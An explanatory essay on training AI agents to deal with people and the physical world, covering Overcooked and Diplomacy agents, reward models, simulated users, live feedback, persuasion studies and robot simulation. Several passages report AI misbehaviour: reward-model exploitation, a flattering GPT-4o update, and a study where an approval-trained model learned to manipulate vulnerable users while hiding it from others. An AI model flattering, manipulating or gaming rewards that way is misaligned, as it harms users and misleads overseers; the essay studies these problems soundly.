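Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to advise people on job offers. One client wants a careful comparison, while another has already decided and wants someone to agree with her, though she won't say so. Clients remember bad advice and trust the next suggestion less. Once they notice that the agent always tells people to ask for more money, some will consult it only when they want to hear that.

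An agent can learn to deal with clients in a simulator only if the simulated clients behave like real ones. Building such clients takes much of the knowledge the agent is supposed to learn, but the task isn't entirely circular. A simulated client can be given facts the agent lacks, such as the client's real aim, and acting on a known aim is easier than discovering a hidden one. Developers can also train a model to imitate real clients rather than specify their behavior by hand. Whether people are too complex to simulate therefore depends on how realistic the simulated people must be and how much human data that realism requires.

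### Cooperation without human data

Self-play has worked best in competitive games, where an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain when a real one makes a mistake. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show why this doesn't hold for cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent chooses the branch that guarantees it 3 points, the person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses the branch where both players could get 8, the person also makes a mistake, and they get 1.

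To test this with people, the researchers built a simple version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Some agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Another trained with a small network that imitated human players. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, then used half of the recordings to train this network and half to train a separate one for testing. The imitation was crude and sometimes walked into the other cook repeatedly, so they made it take a random step whenever it got stuck.

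Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, and each person was paired with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some kitchens, it and a human partner scored higher than two people playing together.

The other agents failed because they had learned rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the test network. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around these habits.

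Their result suggests that an agent needs human data to work with humans, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues found a way to do without it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They suspected that an agent needs varied partners, but not necessarily human ones. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random starting parameters so that they develop different habits. It keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained copy of each. A final agent then trains with all 96 copies, which no longer learn, so it has to adapt to them.

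In a study with 114 people, this agent scored significantly higher than one trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred it as a partner. With a test partner that imitated people, the agent helped to deliver 10.6 soups per game, while a version trained without the untrained and half-trained copies helped to deliver only 4.7. Varying the design of the training partners' networks as well brought no further benefit.

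This is a limited counterexample to the claim that agents need human data to learn to work with people. It is limited partly because the rival agent's model of people came from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, and partly because the kitchens are so small that 96 varied partners can cover most of what a person might do in them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) later got further in the same game. Its agent, trained for a range of conventions, played with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen and scored higher on average than an expert human partner.

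More importantly, all 96 partners wanted to deliver as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows the Fictitious Co-Play agent failing with a partner who has another preference. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person who dislikes onions might reasonably use only tomatoes. The agent added onions to the tomato soup anyway, which made the soup worthless. A developer could add partners who like tomatoes, but only after thinking of that preference, and people have many preferences that no developer will think of.

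### Diplomacy and the human anchor

Language is an even clearer case, because agents that invent their own way to communicate have no reason to arrive at English. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and shows that the same problem arises even in no-press Diplomacy, where players can't talk. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map, and all move at the same time. Nobody can get far without allies, so players have to signal through their moves that they want to cooperate.

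An earlier agent, DORA, learned the game by self-play from random parameters and became superhuman at a two-player version. In the full game, it did well with copies of itself but poorly among players who behaved like people. Starting the self-play from a network that imitated people helped, but the agent still drifted from human conventions as it trained.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept the imitation as an anchor throughout training. Their agent maximises

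expected reward − λ × distance from human play

where the distance measures how much the agent's move probabilities differ from those of the imitation network. The number λ sets the strength of the anchor. The best policy under this rule gives each move a probability proportional to

(how often people play it) × e^(expected reward / λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B is worth 0.1 points more. With λ = 1, the agent plays B about 11 per cent of the time, almost exactly as people do. With λ = 0.1, it plays B 23 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.01, nearly always. The agent uses a range of values for λ when it predicts the other players, and a low one for its own moves. It therefore expects the others to play as people do, and looks for a good reply.

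Two versions of this agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, and all players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games.

Meta's Cicero, which the company described in *Science* later in 2022, also exchanged private messages with other players. Its language model learned from the messages in about 40,000 online games between people, and its planner used a similar anchor. Over 40 games in an online league, it averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 human opponents. Its negotiations were short because each turn lasted five minutes.

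These agents did most of their practice in simulation, so people were not too complex to simulate for this purpose. But the simulation depended on a large record of people doing the same thing. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early Diplomacy agent that learned from more than 150,000 human games. Such records exist because people play Diplomacy online, where a server stores every move and the final result. Hardly anyone has comparable records of salary negotiations, or of managers dealing with their staff, that include the result. Bakhtin and colleagues also noted that nobody had shown that methods without human data, including Fictitious Co-Play, were competitive with people in large cooperative environments.

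### Reward models

Where no such record exists, developers use substitutes for people. The oldest one still in wide use is a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would judge a piece of behaviour. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. The network then learns to give each reply a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

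If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, about 73 per cent of judges would choose A, and if it scores two points higher, 88 per cent would. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new replies without further human judgments.

A reward model reduces the amount of human judgement needed to train an agent. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The robot practised for far longer than that, with the reward model scoring its attempts in place of the person.

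But the reward model is accurate only for behaviour similar to what the judges saw, and an agent that searches for high scores will find the model's mistakes. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in 2022 by treating one large reward model as the correct standard and training smaller ones to predict its outputs. When they trained a language model to score well on a small reward model, its score on the large one rose at first and then fell, while its score on the small one kept rising. Developers limit this by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, the same kind of anchor used in Diplomacy.

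A reward model also replaces only the person who judges the agent's replies. It can score how well a reply to an angry customer reads, but it doesn't simulate how the customer responds, what they remember from the last conversation or whether they take their business elsewhere. To practise a whole conversation, an agent needs something to play the other person.

### Language models as users

The usual solution is to give a language model a role and a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and have it write the customer's messages. This gives the agent a conversation partner, and often a rating at the end, at almost no cost. However, these simulated customers are easier to deal with than most real ones.

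Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference between simulated and human users on τ-bench, a test in which an agent deals with customers of an airline or a shop. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

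The simulated customers were too polite and gave too much information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent of people's messages. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. As a result, the same agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people but in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The true gap may be larger, because the people were also playing a role and had none of their own money at stake.

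Ratings were unreliable too. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more humanlike than people did. The benchmark's automatic check, which tests only whether the shop's or airline's database ends in the right state, often disagreed with the human customers. They rated 71 per cent of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may be the customers' mistakes, because a customer can't see the database. But an agent trained on this check alone would learn little about whether people were satisfied.

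*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so developers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

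An unrealistic simulator could still be useful for training, as the crude imitation was in Overcooked. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model, further trained on messages real people had written to chatbots. Other language models were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out, and scored each conversation.

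Then 283 people used the assistants to write blog posts, stories and personal statements, and chose between two replies at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitation of real users 58.1 per cent of the time.

The first assistant mainly learned to do well with its own simulator. When that simulator played the user, the first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100, almost level with the other assistant's 88.7. It scored 72.9 with the imitation of real users, while the other assistant scored 82.5. A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly, perhaps because it wrote more fluently without writing more like a person. A larger model imitating real users did help. The benefit appeared in open-ended work such as creative writing,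 but the two assistants didn't clearly differ in mathematics or programming.

This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found that four models specially trained to act like people were less realistic than the best general models. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed script about particular orders and payments, which small specialised models do badly, whereas the simulated users of Suh and colleagues needed only a general aim.

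For scripted tasks, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) keeps a general model as the simulated user and improves its instructions. A program generates varied personalities, such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful elderly person, and an evolutionary search rewrites the program until the conversations resemble real ones. Judges thought the resulting users were human 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as for real people, compared with 47 per cent for the default simulator. An agent that had learned from successful conversations with these users completed 36.4 per cent of its tasks with real people, compared with 29.5 per cent for one that had learned only from the default users. The study had 36 participants and 239 chats, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in unwanted actions, from 18.6 to 10.2 per cent, is somewhat stronger evidence of a benefit. The method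 also needs real conversations from the same field to compare with the simulated ones.

The most recent work makes simulated users more informative as well as more realistic. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator with 9 billion parameters on human conversations and 13 common patterns of behaviour. The simulator writes out the user's thoughts, and the training turns these into word-by-word feedback for the agent, which gives it much more to learn from than one score per conversation. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. But other language models played the users in the test, and Suh and colleagues' results show how misleading that can be.

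Simulated users can therefore make agents better with real people, at least in short conversations, and the best evidence so far shows a modest improvement. In each successful case, the simulations were realistic because they drew on records of real users. Computation alone won't produce a useful simulated person, as the simulation premise holds, but the premise is too strong if it means that nobody can build one.

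### Feedback from live users

A company with millions of users can also let its agent learn from them directly, by recording whether they accept each reply, rate it, rephrase the question or leave. The company doesn't have to simulate users, and the training data reflects the variety of its real customers.

This works well when a user's immediate reaction is close to what the developer wants. The code editor Cursor, for instance, suggests a programmer's next edit. In 2025 the company explained a scoring rule of 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and nothing for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

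0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make one only when p is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that an update trained on user responses made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. Releasing a version and collecting enough responses to train the next took about two hours.

Training a model on people's approval works much less well when people like something that isn't good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had shown a worse possibility using simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, a model trained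 for approval learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so an average rating would hardly reveal the manipulation.

Live training also means that the agent's mistakes affect real people. A bad suggestion in a code editor wastes a second of a programmer's time, but a company can't let an agent try thousands of ways to talk to people in debt to see which go wrong. Companies can therefore use live training mostly where the agent is already fairly good.

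### Machines that out-argue experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) found that AI systems influenced people more than experts did, despite these difficulties. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with either an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

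The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After eight hours with it, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. In another experiment, 18 professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised money for years. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a fundraiser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

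Hackenburg and colleagues didn't train any of these systems to persuade. They used general models that were publicly available at the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave them written instructions to rely on facts and evidence, which earlier experiments with people had identified as the best strategy. The developers had pretrained the models on human text and then trained them further with methods they have only partly published. So any practice the models had with human judgements or simulated users came from their general training.

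This is strong evidence that a machine can match experts at a social skill without first practising it on realistic people. But the AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, and it made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and exactly tied with the coached debaters. Tying with some of the world's best debaters is still remarkable, but the result suggests that the AI won by supplying more material rather than by understanding people better.

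The AI may not have needed to understand each person very well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes AI more persuasive, and an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring had only small effects. In the new experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

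The conversations were also short, with a median of six exchanges in 14 minutes, between strangers who would probably never speak again. Nobody had to keep a promise, repair a damaged relationship or discover what the other person was hiding. The study therefore counts against the premise for short written exchanges, where human text already contains many examples of the skill. It is much weaker evidence about managing a team for a year, where a manager has to live with the results of earlier conversations.

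The experiments also show a danger of training agents on people's reactions. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had. Rewarding an agent for changing minds would therefore not train it to tell the truth.

### Results that take months

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied about their political views, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, so the immediate results showed correctly which side was more persuasive but greatly overstated the lasting effect of both. For donations, the AI's lead was no longer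 detectable after about four and a half months.

Slow feedback is a general problem in training agents to deal with people. A judge can compare two replies in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether advice was good, a negotiated contract holds or a manager's team improves. Having many users provides more data but doesn't make the results arrive sooner, as with founding many companies at once. If an agent looks after 10,000 customers on one-year contracts, the developer can use renewals to correct it only once a year.

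An early result can sometimes stand in for the eventual one. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues tested this on a Californian job-training programme and found that employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years quite accurately. This works only if the programme affects later employment solely through the early employment that the economists measured. An agent rewarded for early employment could violate that condition by pushing clients to accept the first job they find, which would raise employment in the first eighteen months but might harm their careers.

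Developers can also ask experienced people to judge intermediate steps, as a senior negotiator might judge an opening offer. This takes minutes, but it limits the agent to what experts can recognise as good. If old records include the final results, a developer can train a value function on them to predict from the first few weeks how a case will end. These predictions become less reliable as the agent finds approaches that the people in the records didn't use.

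A developer would probably train on the quick signal and use the slow one to check it. If the quick signal took a week to appear, the agent with 10,000 customers could go through about fifty revisions before the first contracts came up for renewal. If the signal stopped predicting renewals after the third revision, the developer wouldn't find out until about 47 revisions later.

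## Training agents to act in the physical world

The difficulty in training a robot is getting enough attempts. Feedback is quick, because trainers see at once when a robot drops a cup, whereas people training a career adviser have to wait months for results. But a real robot can only practise in real time, and it breaks things that someone has to clean up. A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster, but this only helps if the simulated cup slips and breaks as a real one would.

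### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at draughts and on intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Similarly, Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving perception and movement for up to a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Walking feels easy because we inherit much of what it takes, which an engineer has to build from scratch.

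Arvind Narayanan disputes this in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are bound to suggest that what is easy for people is hard for computers, and vice versa. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine can acquire without the older abilities it builds on. He warns against taking comfort in the difficulty of robotics, because computer vision was also a standard example of the paradox until deep learning suddenly made it work around 2012.

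Vision is a problem for the evolutionary explanation. Seeing is about as old as moving, so if a skill's age determined how hard it was for machines, the two should have been equally hard. But by 2012 researchers had millions of labelled photographs, and graphics processors fast enough to train models on them. Nobody had a comparable record of people working with their hands. Robots may therefore lag behind chatbots largely because people have recorded so little of what a robot needs to learn, a shortage that developers can reduce.

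### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage is in roboticist Ken Goldberg's *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He reports that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images). Text alone gives a roughly similar figure. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, about 86,000 years. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting as much robot data as a vision-language model is trained on would take about 100,000 years.

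Goldberg doesn't expect to wait 100,000 years, and that figure depends on some questionable assumptions. It treats an hour of robot data as equal to an hour of reading, although nobody knows how the two compare. It assumes that a robot must learn everything from its own data, although one that starts from a vision-language model can already recognize a cup. It also assumes that collection never speeds up, but it did within months. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours (31 years) of data on handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. By 2026, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, developers had collected millions of hours of demonstrations, with each million hours equal to about 114 years.

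A fleet of working robots could go much faster. If 1,000 robots each run for 16 hours a day, they collect

1,000 × 16 × 365 = 5.84 million hours a year

which is about 667 years of continuous experience. They would need 150 years to reach Goldberg's total, and 150,000 robots would need one year. The world's car makers build more vehicles than that in a day, so the quantity of data is an industrial problem rather than an impossible one.

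But what the robots do in those hours matters at least as much. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages, or at most about seven seconds of data per package. The data are excellent for learning to sort packages, and the company has also used them for stacking, which is quite a different job, but they include no examples of opening a jar. In 2024, Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University used more than 40,000 demonstrations to measure the effect of variety. Their robots' performance in new places improved steadily with the number of different places and objects in the training data, whereas extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people could collect enough varied data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at two simple tasks in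 unfamiliar surroundings.

A varied fleet is hard to start because few customers will pay for a robot that can't yet do the job. Developers therefore rely heavily on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records every movement. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. If so, today's robots are already physically capable of many jobs that no program can make them do.

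Goldberg proposes getting robots working sooner by combining learning with conventional engineering, such as programs that calculate a safe path for the arm. People step in when a robot fails, and the working robots gather data that improve the next version. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on this kind of engineering or on collecting more data. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will win in the end, so he disagrees with the optimists mainly about how long that will take.

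### Simulating bodies and objects

Simulated data cost far less than teleoperation if the simulator is accurate enough. A physics engine, the program at the centre of a robot simulator, stores the shape, mass, position and speed of every part of the robot and of each object near it. It then repeats three steps, usually hundreds of times per simulated second:

1. It adds up the forces on each object from gravity, motors and joints.
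2. It finds the objects that touch, and calculates the friction between them and the forces that stop them passing through each other.
3. It updates each object's movement:

new speed = old speed + (force / mass) × time step
new position = old position + new speed × time step

The last step is easy to calculate accurately, but the contact forces in the second step are not. Suppose a gripper holds a half-kilogram glass, which weighs 4.9 newtons, between two fingers. Each finger can support a weight equal to its squeezing force times the coefficient of friction, a number that describes how well the surfaces grip. If the simulator sets this number at 0.5, an agent can learn to squeeze with 5 newtons per finger, which is just enough to hold the simulated glass. If the coefficient for a real, slightly wet glass is 0.4, the same squeeze can support only 4 newtons, and the agent will drop the glass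 every time.

The usual remedy is to vary the simulator's settings at random so the agent can't depend on any one of them. If the friction coefficient ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, an agent that squeezes with 8.2 newtons will hold the glass in every version, but the same grip would crush a paper cup. An agent that can sense and remember slipping can do better by starting gently and tightening its grip when necessary. Developers then copy the trained network onto the real robot, where cameras and joint sensors replace the simulator's output. If the random settings covered real conditions well enough, the robot works without further training.

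Training in simulation often works for walking. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor to train a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross uneven ground, then transferred what it had learned to the real robot. Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported in 2022 that an ANYmal trained in simulation had completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner gave for a person. Walking suits simulation because the manufacturer knows the robot's body accurately, usually only the feet touch anything, and each step can correct a small error in the last one.

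Handling objects leaves less room for error. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulation to turn a block to one target position after another, stopping each trial after 50 successes or when the hand dropped the block. The median was 50 successes in simulation and 13 on the real hand. Without random variation in the simulation during training, the median on the real hand was zero. That variation raised the simulated practice needed from about 3 years to about 100. A year later, OpenAI used about 13,000 simulated years to teach the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, while a separate program decided which faces to turn. The hand solved 60 per cent of moderately scrambled cubes but only 20 per cent of the hardest.

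Goldberg explains that fingertips and objects deform slightly as they touch, and that friction depends on microscopic features of their surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Cloth is also hard to simulate, because a towel can crumple in countless ways and touch itself at thousands of points, all of which the physics engine would have to calculate. So the simulation premise is wrong about walking but, so far, largely right about handling objects. Developers have still made a good deal of progress with laundry by recording real robots, which avoids the need to simulate the cloth.

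### World models learned from video

Instead of writing the physics by hand, developers can train a world model like EfficientZero's, though that one had to cover only a single simple Atari game at a time. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried it with Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and make tools in a landscape of blocks. Their agent, Dreamer 4, never touched the game during training. It had 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including every key press and mouse movement, and learned from them in three stages:

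1. A network learned to predict the next images from the earlier ones and the player's actions.
2. The same network learned to predict what the players would do and when they would earn a reward, for example by obtaining iron.
3. The agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the network's predictions, starting from situations in the recordings. A penalty kept it close to human play, much like the anchor in the Diplomacy agents.

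An experienced player takes about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond, but the world model's predictions use only the previous 9.6 seconds. The agent therefore used a value function to estimate rewards beyond the end of each imagined sequence. Hafner and colleagues also gave it the intermediate tasks in order, so it didn't have to plan the whole task itself. In 1,000 hour-long games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent and an iron one in 29 per cent. It found diamonds in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. No earlier agent had found any without practising in the game itself. Practising inside the world model's predictions helped most with the hardest steps.

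Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to carry out 16 tasks inside the world predicted by Dreamer 4, such as building a wall and riding a boat. The person could complete 14 of them, compared with five in the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model would generate a large building around them. Dreamer 4 also made errors, and the objects a player carried sometimes changed into something else.

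In another experiment, more directly relevant to robots, Hafner and colleagues removed the record of key presses and mouse movements from all but 100 hours of the video. Depending on the measure, the network still gained between 85 and 100 per cent of the accuracy that the full record had added. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's estimate, but none of it includes motor commands, and Goldberg thinks that extracting precise movements from it will remain too difficult for the foreseeable future. Dreamer 4 suggests that a world model may not need movement data for most of its training. However, the Minecraft recordings all show the same game from the player's viewpoint, while a cooking video shows somebody else's hands from across the kitchen, without showing how hard they grip.

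A later edition of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares Dreamer 4's training to a language model's, since both start with a large body of human data and continue with reinforcement learning. It also notes that such a detailed world model runs more slowly than its predecessors. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on video of real robots, and people could use it to make a simulated arm pick up objects or turn over a bowl, but the team didn't use it to train a real robot.

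Google DeepMind's Genie models aim to produce any world that a user describes. The first, from 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of video of platform games. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, although most of its examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported that Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. DeepMind didn't give details of the training data, but Hafner and colleagues say that models of this kind learned from varied real video and games.

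At first DeepMind used Genie 3's worlds only to test its game-playing agent, SIMA, by giving it places to reach. In November 2025 the company reported that a later version, SIMA 2, had improved by practising in these worlds, with a Gemini model setting and scoring the tasks. But an agent in Genie 3 can do little beyond moving around, so SIMA 2 couldn't have learned to handle objects there.

DeepMind announced its world model Genie 4 in October 2026, with better collisions and more natural human movement. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. According to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), subscribers can currently control it for about one minute at a time, less than the three minutes Genie 3 now allows. In one demonstration, Gemini broke a task into steps while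 Genie 4 generated video of a humanoid robot playing draughts. The aim is to rehearse robot tasks before trying them in the real world, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. Nobody has yet shown that a real robot learned anything from the video.

A minute is long enough to practise picking up a cup, so for many tasks accuracy is a bigger concern than duration. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) mentions errors in Genie 3's physics and people who appeared to walk backwards. Those errors are visible, but a generated glass could look perfect and still be less slippery than a real one. An agent trained to maximize reward would learn to rely on the extra grip, just as language models learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. DeepMind still lists complex physical interactions among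 Genie 4's unsolved problems.

### Robots that start from language models

The strongest recent robot models combine real robot data with a network already trained on text and images. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes one of them, π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. It consists of a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and a smaller network that turns Gemma's output into movements. While the robot works, a small world model generates images of what the next stage should look like. The training data include slow and failed attempts, labeled as such, so the developers don't have to discard them.

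Pretraining on text and images helps with acting. In the Minecraft experiments, an agent that started from Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games, while OpenAI's best agent trained only on recordings did not regularly get past wooden sticks. Dreamer 4, which learned to predict video, made the pickaxe in 29 per cent of games. This suggests that video prediction may be even better preparation, although Dreamer 4 also practised by reinforcement learning.

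Most of the impressive results with real robots come from the companies that sell them. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first model, π0, in 2024. For π0.5 in 2025, it added about 400 hours from mobile robots in about 100 homes, and reported that the robots could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen. It said that with data from that many homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained on data from that home. The company also reports that π0.7 made an industrial robot fold T-shirts with 80 per cent success, although the training data included no examples of that robot folding anything. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first try with the same robot, though they would presumably have improved with practice.

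Physical Intelligence concedes that its training data are too large and varied for anyone to be sure which tasks are new to π0.7. The model could put a sweet potato into an air fryer if a person talked it through the steps, and the company found only two episodes in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer. But The Decoder found that a public dataset also used in training shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle in it.

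In September 2026 Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported that its Helix 2.5 model had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots finished the whole job, as Figure required, in 56 per cent of trials, which is still too unreliable to be much help in a household. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a model without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9 per cent. If the comparison is fair, recordings of people can replace a lot of robot data.

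Generalist AI claims to have found a scaling law for robots. As it increased its training data towards 270,000 hours, its models' error in predicting the next movement on later tasks fell along a power law, similar to the one the Chinchilla formula describes for text. Such a law would let a developer estimate how much a given amount of extra data would improve the predictions. It wouldn't necessarily let them estimate how much less often the robot would drop a cup, because a movement can be almost exactly right and still miss the handle.

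Independent results are scarcer and weaker. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version of π0 on their own robot in 2025, in more than 300 trials with everyday objects. On average it got about 42 per cent of the way through a task, and it sometimes froze. That model is now old, and nobody outside the companies appears to have published a comparable test of π0.7 or Helix 2.5.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invites customers to upload data from their own robots and train the company's latest model further for each application. The company says the model reduces the amount of data a customer needs, but a generally competent robot wouldn't need a new set of demonstrations for every job. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's admission that "Real-world robotic applications are not easy".

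### Touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that most of these companies are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger, but video records none of what they detect. He describes an experiment at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

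Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language, but he says engineers in those fields already knew how to record what mattered. Telephone companies had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and cameras and writing already captured what mattered in images and language. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks also suspects that people handle objects by following a plan and adjusting it by touch, whereas most robot training links what the robot senses directly to its next action. He expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable.

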